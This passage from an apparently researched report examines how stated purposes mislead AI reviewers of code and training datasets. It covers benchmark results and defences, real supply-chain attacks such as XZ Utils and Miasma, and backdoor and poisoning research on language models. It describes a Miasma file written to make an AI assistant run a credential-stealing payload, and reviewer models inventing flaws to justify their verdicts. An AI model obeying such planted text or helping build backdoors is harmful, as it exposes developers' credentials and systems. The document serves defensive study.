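| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% / 96.8% | 3.6% / 2.0% | 0.1, 0.3 |
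| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% / 68.4% | 8.5% / 5.2% | 0.0, 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% / 95.2% | 53.8% / 49.2% | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% / 92.8% | 79.4% / 66.4% | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% / 95.7% | 75.5% / 54.9% | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% / 88.0% | 88.8% / 71.2% | 0.5, 0.7 |

GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished vulnerable files from fixed ones, whether it was asked a neutral question or told that the code was safe. Under the neutral question, it flagged nearly every file, with a detection rate of 97.2% and a false-alarm rate of 96.8%. When told that the code was safe, it flagged almost none, and those rates fell to 3.6% and 2.0%. The description changed its criterion, meaning how readily it flagged a file, while its sensitivity (d′) stayed close to zero. The small differences in d′ could easily be noise.

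Suppose GPT-4o-mini checked 1,000 files, ten of them vulnerable. At these rates, it would flag about 968 files under the neutral question, so a person would still have to read nearly all the code. If it were told that the code was safe, it would flag about 20 files, probably including none of the ten vulnerable ones.

The task was hard because half the files had more than 700 lines and a typical fix changed about five lines. The false-alarm rates are also overstated, because some of the "fixed" files contained other flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 of these false alarms and found that a quarter pointed to real, unrelated bugs. The share was 57.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the table understates how well it performed.

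The detection rates also overstate the models' performance, because a flag on a vulnerable file counted even if the model gave the wrong reason. Under the neutral question, Claude Opus 4.5 named the actual vulnerability in 54.0% of the vulnerable files it flagged. When told that the code was safe, it flagged fewer files but named the actual vulnerability in 61.5% of them. Multiplied by the detection rates, these shares mean that it identified the flaw in about 52% of all vulnerable files under the neutral question and 55% under the safe framing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 41% and 44%. With these two models, the reassurance mostly removed flags raised for the wrong reason. But GPT-4o-mini identified the real flaw in only 8 of the 247 vulnerable files when told that they were safe.

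Weaker reassurance had less effect. A mild suggestion that the code was secure cut detection by 23 points in GPT-4o-mini and 54 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but by less than two points in each of the other four models.

In all of these tests, the statement about safety was part of the question. A model might reasonably give more weight to a claim from the person asking it for help than to one from a stranger who submitted code, so the results may overstate how much a contributor's description matters.

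### When adjusting to context is reasonable

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight models with a wider range of context, including who had written the code, how the request described the task and what an earlier check had concluded. They compared reassuring and alarming versions of this context on 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 fixed ones. When the context moved a model's detection rate by one percentage point, its false-alarm rate moved by about 0.99 points in the same direction. The context made models more or less willing to flag code, but no better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code.

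A description sometimes had the opposite of its expected effect. GPT-5.2, for example, flagged less code when told that an earlier check had found the code vulnerable. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which tested AI models that audit other models, found that extra background information also had inconsistent effects. Giving one auditor a codebase moved its results in opposite directions for two of the models it was auditing. It would be hard to predict how a given AI reviewer will respond to a given description without testing.

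A reviewer can have good reason to adjust to context. If experienced programmers write fewer vulnerabilities, it makes sense to demand more evidence before flagging their code. Shahriar and colleagues argue that a model making good use of an alarming description would look more closely, which should raise detection without raising false alarms. They also found that models often invented a flaw to support their new verdict, which is good evidence that the models weren't looking more closely. Changing the threshold for flagging code can still be reasonable, since the right threshold depends on how likely a flaw is. The problem in a security review is that an attacker may have written the context.

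Information about the author changed detection more for flaws that take some reasoning to find, such as a division by zero (17.0 points on average), than for flaws with a recognisable pattern (8.6 points). A payload that fits its dataset's stated purpose also lacks an obvious pattern, which is one reason to expect descriptions to affect how reviewers judge datasets.

If a description only moves the criterion, a defender can partly counter this by asking the reviewer to rank rows by how suspicious they are instead of approving or rejecting them. A general assurance that a billing dataset is safe might make every row seem slightly less suspicious, but the most suspicious rows would still rank highest. Ranking would help much less if the description explained the poisoned rows in particular. For example, "vulnerable code for security teaching" gives a reviewer a reason to excuse only the insecure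 code, which would reduce the reviewer's sensitivity as well as move the criterion.

Comments inside the code seem to influence AI reviewers less than descriptions around it. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026) tested misleading comments on eight leading models, and Shahriar and colleagues cite it as evidence that leading models have become resilient to such comments. The test used 100 code samples, so it may have missed smaller effects.

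### Claims a reviewer can check

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two working review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on 33 changes that would have brought back known vulnerabilities in real software projects. Across 264 attempts, crude claims of authority or correctness turned only one rejection into an approval, and the tool rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. Such claims sometimes drew suspicion. Claude Code wrote in one review that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments". It also rejected a change it had approved with a plain description, because the new description contradicted the code. But more carefully argued descriptions often got the changes approved.

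In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) help to explain why some claims work and others don't. They asked eight AI reviewers to approve or reject 1,062 proposed changes that would bring back known vulnerabilities. The same code appeared with different descriptions. The reviewers could read and search the project's files, and their instructions didn't mention security.

The reviewers often caught claims that they could check against the change itself. For example, even a fairly weak model might notice if a description mentioned new tests and the change contained none. They often accepted claims they had no way to check, such as a reference to a discussion that had supposedly taken place elsewhere. Other claims depended on code elsewhere in the project, such as that a deleted safety check was redundant because another part of the program did the same job. The reviewers could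 have looked for that code, but they often repeated the explanation and approved the change without doing so. Reviewers therefore need to be made to check the evidence as well as given access to it.

The stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected roughly 70% or more of the changes under every kind of description, while weaker models rejected less than 40% under some. GPT-5.5 investigated more thoroughly than most of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 was unusually ready to question motives and described the justification as fabricated or the change as a likely attack in about a quarter of its reviews.

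The comparison is a little unfair to two of the weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. Melo and colleagues started with 2,250 changes and kept only those that at least one of these two had approved, which was bound to lower their scores. Three other models also did poorly without this disadvantage, so the gap is probably real.

Every change in the test was harmful, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore can't show whether the stronger models were better at recognising harmful changes or just stricter. These models sometimes rejected changes without understanding the danger. For one common type of memory error, Claude Opus 4.7 explained the security problem in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%, although both often described the programming mistake correctly.

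Melo and colleagues also ran each review only once, which makes some striking comparisons hard to interpret. GLM-5 approved some changes under the description that misled it most, but rejected over 80% of them when the same code came with other descriptions. Chance could explain much of this reversal, because GLM-5 rejected most of the changes it reviewed. The overall difference between checkable and uncheckable claims is better evidence because it appeared across many changes and several models.

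Dataset documentation is full of claims that a reviewer can't check from the file, such as who wrote the answers, why the customer wanted them or which team has already approved the data. If AI reviewers treat these claims as they treated uncheckable claims about code, the least informative parts of a stated purpose could be among the most reassuring. People can make the same mistake, as researchers showed with the Linux "hypocrite commits", deliberately flawed changes that they presented as ordinary contributions.

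### Hiding the description

The simplest defence is to hide the description from the reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this with 32 harmful changes that a review tool had approved under a persuasive description. When they removed only the main description, the tools clearly rejected 16. When they also removed the other accompanying text, including code comments and the short notes that programmers save with each change, the tools rejected 12 of the remaining 16.

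The four exceptions don't count against the method, because the tools had also approved these changes when they had a plain description. One brought back a flaw that affected only a set-up the software's developers advised against. The other three got through because of a bug in CodeRabbit, which rejected all three once the researchers simulated a fix.

Removing only the main description worked much better for Claude Code, which then rejected 12 of 17 changes, than for CodeRabbit, which rejected 4 of 15. CodeRabbit evidently relied more on the other text. Someone hiding a dataset's stated purpose would similarly have to consider everything that might reveal it, including the file name, column headings and any covering message.

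Telling reviewers to ignore the context is easier than removing it, but it worked less reliably and, unlike removal, can't guarantee that the context has no influence. Shahriar and colleagues added misleading context to code whose flaws a model had already found, and measured how many of those flaws it then missed. They repeated the test with a warning that the context might come from the person submitting the code. The warning cut the share of missed flaws from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with the warning, missing 25% instead of 16%. The five open-weight models still missed between 39% and 88%.

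Hiding text from a reviewer is also harder with training data than with code. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so a reviewer loses nothing essential by not seeing them. But a purpose stated inside the rows can change what the model learns, as it did with the insecure code. Only the description outside the rows can be removed without changing the data.

Even then, the reviewer loses information it may need to judge whether a row belongs in the dataset. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested hiding the description only on harmful changes, so they didn't measure how many honest changes the tools would reject for lack of an explanation. That number matters a lot to anyone planning to use the method every day.

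The auditor that Egler and colleagues built gives some idea of how well a reviewer can do without a stated purpose. They tested it on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each one 20 times. When the auditor could question the trained model and use several other tools, it caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When it could only read rows of the dataset, it caught 23.1%. The 1% rate is a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs, so these figures could change noticeably in a larger test.

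One of the harmless datasets was the version of the insecure code meant for teaching security. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could still consider it harmful, because someone might use the trained model to get working attacks. An innocent purpose stated in the rows evidently doesn't guarantee approval. The researchers also tried and failed to distract the auditor, but they expect a sophisticated attacker could succeed.

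### Checking the description

Melo and colleagues recommend a different remedy, in which the reviewer first lists the claims in the description and then tests each one against the change, the surrounding code, the project's history or independent evidence. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) proposes a similar method for reviewing the security of code changes. The reviewer treats everything the contributor supplies, including comments and tests, as untrusted and must verify any claim that the code is safe.

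SEVRA-BENCH didn't test this remedy, but its results give some reason to expect it would help. Weaker reviewers often approved changes after repeating an explanation they could have investigated. A list of claims would at least make the unchecked ones obvious.

The documentation for the billing dataset, whose answers keep recommending one company, might claim that the rows are customer-service chats about bills, that trained staff wrote the answers and that the client asked for its own products to be mentioned. A reviewer can check the subject of the chats by reading them, but must ask someone outside the review about the other two claims, ideally using contact details that didn't come from the documentation. The answer about the client's request would show whether the recommendations were a payload or part of the job.

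Some claims will remain uncheckable, and honest providers make many of them, so rejecting every dataset that contains one would be impractical. A more workable rule is to ignore these claims and keep the rest of the description. A row that would be unacceptable without them then stays unacceptable.

Checking the description against the data is better than hiding it from the reviewer when the description is false or when the reviewer needs it to understand the rows. Hiding it is more useful when it is true but incomplete, because a reviewer with no claims to check has to describe the data from scratch. An AI reviewer might notice the repeated company name because nobody had told it that the dataset was about bills.

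A defender can have one AI reviewer read the rows without the description and write its own account of what they teach. Another can then compare that account with the stated purpose and investigate the differences. The order matters because a reassuring description may influence how a reviewer interprets everything it reads afterwards. Human review would require separate people or a strict order of work, whereas with AI the defender only needs to start a fresh copy.

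Fresh copies also let a defender test directly whether a stated purpose is hiding something. The defender can run the same review with and without the description and look for rows that the reviewer flags only when the description is missing. Some of these rows will be innocent and properly explained by the description, so a person would have to look at them. The extra reviews needn't cost much. Egler and colleagues estimate that a simple audit, in which the auditor read the data and questioned the models, cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120.

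A single change of verdict would be weak evidence, however, because AI reviewers can give different verdicts on the same change. Alexopoulos and colleagues took harmful changes that the tools had rejected under a plain description and had each one reviewed ten more times. Claude Code approved the change in 4% of these reviews and CodeRabbit in 8%. In a dataset with thousands of rows, even half that rate would produce many reversals unrelated to the description. Repeating both versions of the review several times would help separate a framing effect from this noise.

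## Software and model supply-chain cases in which a legitimate purpose hid a payload

Most of the evidence on how descriptions affect reviewers comes from experiments, but there are also real cases in software. In a supply-chain attack, someone puts harmful code into a program or package that other developers rely on, and those developers then install it themselves. The table compares three such attacks and one unauthorised experiment. In all four, the code came with an ordinary explanation.

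| Case | Stated purpose | What a reviewer could have seen | What exposed it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Sample files for testing a compression tool | No test used the files | Slow logins and error reports | 33 days from the harmful release |
| event-stream, 2018 | A small new feature | Encrypted data in a supposed test file | A puzzling warning message | 46 days from the harmful version |
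| "Hypocrite commits", 2020 | Small fixes to Linux | A flaw within a few lines of code | The researchers' own announcement | About three months |
| Miasma at Microsoft, June 2026 | A routine code change | The change touched no source code | Outside researchers and probably an automated check | Hours |

The explanation mattered much more in some of these cases than in others, partly because several attackers could publish code without anyone's approval.

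### XZ Utils

For years a volunteer named Lasse Collin ran XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in many Linux systems. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first harmless patch, or proposed change, in October 2021, followed by many useful ones. Meanwhile other accounts, probably fake, complained to Collin about slow progress and urged him to share control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code directly.

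On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added test files that hid the main part of a backdoor. The backdoor would let the attacker run commands on other people's machines without logging in. A compression tool needs sample files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them properly. The project's documentation had long explained that people had made many of these samples by hand, so no more readable version existed. Anyone who opened one would therefore expect meaningless data.

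Describing the new files as "test data" gave the payload a plausible cover. An unreadable file with no explanation would look odd in most projects. The description was also true of the older files in the same folder, which made it more believable for the new ones.

A reviewer could still have checked the label on the new files. Andres Freund, the engineer who found the backdoor, reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that no test in the first harmful release used the files, and that the packaged download contained a line missing from the project's public code. Searching the project for a test that used the files would have taken minutes and required no decoding, but a reviewer would have had to doubt the label first. AI code reviewers showed a similar weakness when they repeated claims about other parts of a project without looking there.

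Jia Tan also gave plausible reasons for later changes. In early March, a memory-error checker began reporting problems in the new version. Jia Tan then repaired the backdoor by replacing two of the test files, and explained that the originals came from random data and the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

Freund had noticed that logins on his test systems were using a lot of processor time. He measured a failed login at about 0.8 seconds with the harmful version and 0.3 without it. The slow logins and the memory errors led him to the backdoor. He warned the Linux distributors privately on 28 March and announced it publicly the next day. By then the harmful versions had reached mostly pre-release systems.

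Luck played a large part in the backdoor's discovery. Freund described himself as "*not* a security researcher", and a less curious engineer might have put up with half a second's delay. The attackers were also unlucky because another developer had proposed a routine clean-up of a different program, which would apparently have disabled the backdoor. The *Timeline* cites speculation that the proposal made them hurry.

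### event-stream

In 2018 an attacker took over event-stream, a JavaScript package on which 3,931 other packages depended. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) puts the harmful code's downloads at 8 million, although the code did nothing on most of the machines it reached. The *Timeline* suggests that XZ was the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software, but event-stream seems to be an earlier one.

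Event-stream's author, Dominic Tarr, owned 422 packages and hadn't released a new version of event-stream for about two years. A user called right9ctrl offered to help add a feature, and Tarr gave them the right to publish. The feature came from a small separate package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless when right9ctrl added it on 9 September. On 5 October, a harmful version of flatmap-stream appeared, and new installations of event-stream fetched it automatically.

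A careful reviewer who checked both packages in September would have been right to approve them. A provider could likewise change a dataset after a customer has reviewed it, so an approval should apply only to the exact version reviewed.

npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, an account by the company that ran the package registry, explains that the attacker kept the payload encrypted in a file disguised as test data. It unlocked only when developers at Copay, a bitcoin wallet, built their app. It then stole the keys to accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin, or 1,000 of the related currency Bitcoin Cash. Copay at first believed that it had released no affected versions, but later confirmed that it had.

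The payload did nothing outside Copay's build process, so almost anyone could test the package and find nothing wrong. In this respect it resembled a model backdoor, with the build process as the trigger. A reviewer might have wondered why such a small package needed encrypted test data, but couldn't have read the data without the key.

The attack was discovered because the code used an outdated encryption function, which triggered a warning. A programmer reported the warning on 29 October without knowing its cause. Another user traced it to a suspected attack on 20 November, and npm removed the package on 26 November. Snyk thinks the attack could have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

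The label "test data" probably mattered less here than it did in the XZ case, because Tarr had handed over control of the package and nobody had to approve what right9ctrl published. The attacker's offer of help was the more useful explanation, since it secured the right to publish.

### The "hypocrite commits"

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether flawed code could get past the reviewers who had to approve it. In August 2020, their team sent patches under false names to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flawed patches looked like small fixes but would also have introduced security bugs. The researchers argued that these bugs would be hard to spot, even in a patch of a few lines, because the surrounding code was complex.

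IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted their paper, and its programme committee later reinvestigated it. The conference's statement (IEEE S&P, 2021) lists five patches. Three were deliberately flawed, and the Linux developers accepted none of them. The fourth was a valid fix, which the developers accepted, and the researchers had sent the fifth by accident. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) lists four patches, one of them valid, and reports that all four were stopped during review. The two accounts differ on whether the valid patch was accepted, but agree that no deliberate flaw reached Linux.

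The rejection of all three patches is weak evidence that the review worked. The committee found that the developers rejected them for various reasons, not necessarily related to the bugs. The sample is also small, and a review process that missed 60% of such patches would still reject all three about 6% of the time. The committee also concluded that the experiments didn't convincingly support the paper's main claims.

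The study also couldn't have measured a framing effect, because the researchers didn't send the same code with different descriptions. Even if the developers had accepted all three patches, they might have missed the bugs no matter how the patches were described.

### Consent and the university's response

The researchers hadn't asked permission because the maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021). Their concern was valid, since people who know that a test is under way may look harder than usual. The experiments on poisoned pictures and code have the same weakness.

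The programme committee argued that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have been at least as informative and much less likely to cause harm. Participants could agree to review code without knowing which patches were flawed, and the researchers could vary the patch descriptions. The committee also objected to the deception, the failure to debrief the developers, and the risk of putting bugs into critical software.

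The committee accepted some of the blame. The paper's review scores had put it in the top 5% of submissions, and nobody followed up when one committee member briefly raised an ethical concern. The committee didn't ask the researchers to consult their university's ethics board until after it had accepted the paper. The board decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects, but the committee later found that the researchers had given the board too little detail about the experiment.

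Developers argued about how serious the breach was. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the study to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. Another replied that a company authorises those tests and that its employees have usually agreed to terms covering them. The Linux developers had not agreed to any such terms. The comparison still shows that people can consent to occasional tests without knowing when one will come.

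Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer and one of the unwitting subjects, told Times Higher Education (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021) that he was unhappy to find out afterwards. Michael Oakes, a senior research official at the university, agreed that the researchers should have sought permission, but he thought university departments should oversee this kind of research rather than ethics boards.

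The public dispute began in April 2021, after the same research group sent new patches to Linux. Kroah-Hartman banned the whole university from contributing. On 21 April, Heimdahl and Terveen (2021) announced in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* that their department had suspended the research. The university later apologised, and the researchers withdrew the paper. Linux's technical advisory board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide for researchers who work with kernel developers.

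The April patches turned out to be poor work sent in good faith. Kees Cook (2021), a kernel developer who replied to criticism of the investigation, agreed that an earlier message had failed to separate deliberate flaws from honest mistakes. This looks like a reverse framing effect, in which knowing who had sent the code made ordinary errors look malicious. Rechecking the university's past contributions also took a lot of work, and one commenter on LWN noted that the advisory board's report thanked 85 developers for doing it.

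### Miasma

Jia Tan spent two years earning trust, whereas the people behind Miasma exploited the trust other developers had already earned. Miasma is a worm, a self-spreading program that steals passwords and access keys from developers' computers and uses them to publish more harmful code under those developers' names.

*AI Security Incident Case*, an account by the security company NSFOCUS, describes several waves of attacks in June 2026. In the first, attackers hijacked the credentials used to publish a group of Red Hat packages and released harmful versions of 32 of them. These versions carried valid signatures under SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built. The signatures correctly showed that the packages had come through the expected publishing system, but provenance records alone can't establish that code is safe.

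On 5 June the worm reached Microsoft. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, reports that someone used a contributor's stolen account to add a commit to one of the company's projects. The commit message described a specific edit to the source code, but the commit edited no source code. It added five files and was backdated six years. When a developer opened the project in certain editors or AI coding tools, the payload ran and stole the developer's credentials. One of the files, written for an AI assistant to read, described running the payload as a normal part of setting up the project.

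The message was false, as anyone could have seen by comparing it with the list of changed files. But the attacker probably didn't have to get it past a reviewer. Kurmi describes the attacker pushing the change straight into the project, and recommends requiring a review of every change. The message could still have misled someone who later read the project's history. The instruction to the AI assistant had a more direct use, because an assistant that followed it would run the payload itself.

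Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in 105 seconds. Kurmi infers from the speed that this was automatic, and credits independent researcher Adnan Khan with first disclosing the incident. An earlier attack through the same account was exposed even faster. On 19 May, a user reported harmful versions of the project's Python package 95 minutes after the first appeared, and Microsoft confirmed their removal ten minutes later.

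These attacks lasted hours, while those on XZ Utils and event-stream lasted weeks. One likely reason is that many people have a chance to notice a worm that steals from everyone it reaches. The event-stream payload activated only for one company, and the XZ backdoor only on a hidden command from its owner. A payload in training data could be of either kind, but a backdoor with a rare trigger is more like the two that lasted weeks.

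The figure of 73 counts disabled repositories, not infected ones, and Kurmi documents a harmful change in only one of them. In a statement quoted in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, Microsoft said it had restored all the repositories after review and notified a small number of customers. Some of the others may have been false alarms. At least one contained a tool that many companies used to deploy their software, and disabling the repository stopped their deployments.

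Other attackers have exploited trusted names in AI. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a code editor add-on that used the name of Anthropic's coding tool. Kovacs's *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (2026) reports two harmful releases of Microsoft's own package for building AI agents. A familiar name can work much like a stated purpose, because developers think they already know what the software is for.

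### Harmful files and harmful training

These attacks ran harmful code on someone's computer in the usual way and did not require a model to learn anything. The same can happen with files on a public model repository, because some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the file. Someone who downloads a model for sorting film reviews might have their passwords stolen as soon as they load it. The model might also sort reviews well, so its stated purpose would be true.

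This danger is serious but familiar. Scanners can search a file for code that shouldn't be there, and developers can insist on formats that store only the model's numbers. Datasets sometimes come with loading scripts, which need the same precautions as any other program.

Neither precaution helps with behaviour that a model learned in training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model doesn't execute malicious code. Its backdoor is stored in the model's weights with everything else it learned, so the file can pass even a perfect scan for malicious code.

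AI agents combine the two dangers because they can run the commands that a model writes. Microsoft's security researchers published a warning about this in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on that warning, planted backdoors in two downloadable code-writing models for *Kerkoporta*, a study published the same month. In the most successful case, the trigger produced the harmful command 96.2% of the time. Some of the poisoned models also scored higher than the clean ones on standard tests of usefulness.

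That second result matters more for stated purposes because someone could truthfully publish such a model as an improved coding assistant. A customer who tested it would find good evidence for adopting it and no sign of the payload. This is the closest of the AI examples to XZ Utils, which also did its advertised job well.

In the scenario that Syros and colleagues consider, the attacker trains the model and publishes only the model, so the customer never sees the training data. The study therefore doesn't show whether a dataset reviewer would have noticed anything. The researchers also found that coding agents were harder to backdoor than ordinary chatbots, although they expect backdooring agents to become easier.

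### From laboratory to real use

None of these real attacks used a training dataset with a cover task. They show that an ordinary explanation can help hide harmful code, but the evidence that training data can carry a hidden payload comes mainly from laboratory experiments. Artists' use of Nightshade is an exception, though it relies little on a stated purpose.

Microsoft has also studied how small changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could create a backdoor. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the company had not yet seen anyone use this technique in a real attack.

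The lack of sightings offers little reassurance. According to Microsoft's earlier work on detection, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so a successful attack might leave nothing to report. Attacks may also be rare, because an attacker who wants passwords has little reason to poison a dataset when stealing one developer's account works within hours. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell which is right from the lack of sightings alone.

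The software cases are also a biased sample. XZ Utils and event-stream became famous because the attacks got past the people who might have stopped them, while an attack that a reviewer rejects rarely gets a detailed public history. The successful cases are good evidence that a plausible explanation can work, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

### Where the comparison with software fails

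The biggest difference is that people can read code to find out what it does. This was hard with XZ Utils and event-stream because the attackers had made the payloads unreadable. But once someone became suspicious, investigators could extract the hidden code and follow what it did step by step. Freund's first public report described much of how the XZ backdoor worked.

A dataset has no equivalent hidden instruction to extract. Its effect also depends on the model that learns from it, as the experiments with number lists showed. An investigator who suspects a dataset can train a model on it and look for strange behaviour, but might not know which question would bring that behaviour out, so finding nothing does not clear the dataset. Finished models are no easier to clear. Syros and colleagues note that nobody can inspect a model's weights the way programmers inspect source code, and that no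 established procedure can certify a downloaded model as free of backdoors.

A poisoned model is also less likely to be discovered by accident. The XZ backdoor slowed logins because it ran extra code. A language model with a backdoor usually does as much calculation per word as a clean copy, so it wouldn't be noticeably slower. It also wouldn't produce a warning about an outdated function, as event-stream did. Its developers might notice an odd answer, but chatbots give odd answers for many other reasons.

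Recovering from poisoned training data is also harder than recovering from compromised software. The Linux distributor Debian went back to an older version of XZ Utils on the day Freund reported the problem, but deleting a poisoned dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Developers can return to a model from before the poisoning if they kept one and know when the poisoning happened. Further training may not be enough. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors.

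In one respect, however, data is easier to defend than software. Removing a harmless piece of software can break everything that depends on it, as Microsoft's customers found when GitHub disabled the deployment tool. Removing some harmless rows from a large dataset usually has little effect on the model. A data reviewer can therefore discard more suspicious material than a software reviewer can, as long as the remaining rows still cover everything important the model needs to learn.

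## Checks that do not rely on the stated purpose

A reviewer who never sees a misleading description can't be influenced by it, but still has to judge the rows by how they look. Other checks, which also do not require the stated purpose to be true, examine where the data came from, how a model responds to it, or what the trained model has learned.

### Where the data came from

Provenance records range from a provider's own account of a dataset to cryptographic evidence that nobody has changed the file. The best-known template for the first kind is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its questions cover who collected the data and how, what they removed, and who maintains it. The first question is why someone created the dataset, so a datasheet is partly a longer version of the stated purpose. The other answers are more useful to a sceptical customer,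 who can contact the people named or compare the data with its claimed source.

Cryptographic records are harder to fake. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, so a customer can compare hashes to check whether a file matches the one the provider published. A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file, because producing the signature requires a secret key. A chain-of-custody record lists everyone who handled the data and what they changed, ideally with a new hash and signature at each step.

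Suppose the billing dataset came with all of these, but one of the vendor's employees had added the extra product recommendations before the vendor signed the file. The hash would match and the signature would be valid, as the signatures on the first Miasma packages were. The records would make it possible to detect a file swapped after the customer had reviewed it. They establish the data's origin and integrity, but not what anyone intended it to do.

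Official guidance mostly concerns origin and integrity too. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to use reliable sources, track provenance, and protect data with hashes and digital signatures. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. The vendor of the billing dataset could honestly sign such a certificate, because it wouldn't know what its employee had done.

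NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks recommends hashes for data downloaded from the web. Providers distribute some large image collections as lists of web addresses, and each customer downloads the pictures. If a website has changed hands since the provider compiled the list, its new owner can replace the pictures. Comparing hashes exposes the replacement, but it also flags pictures that someone has only resized.

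Good provenance records can make poisoned data rarer before review begins. They don't refute any premise of the argument against trusting approval, since reviewers still use the stated purpose and harmful data can still look right. In the earlier example, one dataset in 100 carried a payload, and a lax review that approved 85% of the poisoned ones barely changed that rate. If buying only from known suppliers cut the starting rate to one in 1,000, the same lax review would leave a payload in about 0.09% of approved datasets, compared with about 0.1% after a much stricter review of the original datasets. Nobody has measured how much provenance lowers the rate, and it would do little to prevent poisoning by a trusted supplier's own staff.

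### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A developer can run a dataset through a model before training on it and measure how the model responds internally. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for preference data. Each row has a request and two answers, one marked as preferred, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. The preferred answers may share features nobody meant to reward, such as extra links or fewer refusals.

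The tool uses a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's activations into many separate features. Many of these match a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request or discussing scripture. The tool groups features that tend to appear together, and groups rows whose answers cover similar subjects. For each group of rows and each concept, it then calculates:

Δ = average of u inside the group − average of u outside it

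Here u is how much more a concept appears in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. If Δ is large and positive, the tool predicts that training will strengthen the concept in answers on that subject. The subtraction matters because preferred answers are often longer and so contain more of almost every concept.

The researchers tested the predictions on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 answer pairs. They compared the predicted changes with the actual changes in the model's answers after training. Across the whole dataset, the predictions had an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For concepts tied to a particular kind of request, R² fell to 0.58.

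Dolci is a good test of how far an innocent description can be trusted, because its makers were trying to improve their models. Yet it contained pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request presented as fiction and the rejected answer refused. As the tool predicted, the trained model scored worse on safety tests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of this research, describes other unexpected changes. The model offered many more links on sensitive topics, almost all invented, and flattered people who proposed nonsensical ideas about physics. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior that few people would think to test for in advance.

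This approach assumes that training responds to patterns in the data, whatever the description says, and tries to measure those patterns. It records how the model responds to the data instead of relying on a reader, who may not notice that the data is harmful. A person still has to decide which predicted changes are unwanted.

The tool is weakest on rare material, which is a serious problem for detecting poison. Many of the specific groups in Dolci made up only about 0.1% of the data, which the researchers give as a likely reason for the poorer predictions. Poison can be rarer still, since 250 poisoned rows in a million is a quarter of that share. To test the tool on a known problem, the researchers added talk of goblins to 5% of the data, and the trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Goodfire reports that its tool found the problem and that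 changes to the training removed it, but 5% is a much larger share than 250 rows in a million.

Goodfire also sells the tool, and admits that its fixes only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery. The method needs pairs of answers to compare, but ordinary fine-tuning data has only one answer per request. The company lists extending the method to that kind of data as future work.

Sun, Conmy and Engels found a related result with Olmo 3, a model from the family that Dolci was made for. Ordinary fine-tuning strengthened the model's safety-related values, and preference training weakened them. The researchers could predict the changes from preference training using only the dataset, by checking whether the difference between the preferred and rejected answers pointed towards or away from each value inside the model. However, someone has to choose which values to check, and most lists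 would omit a preference for one company's products. *Where do LLM values come from*, an overview of such tools, notes a similar limit in another tool, which predicts unintended behaviours only if the user knows which type to look for.

### An agent that audits the data and the model

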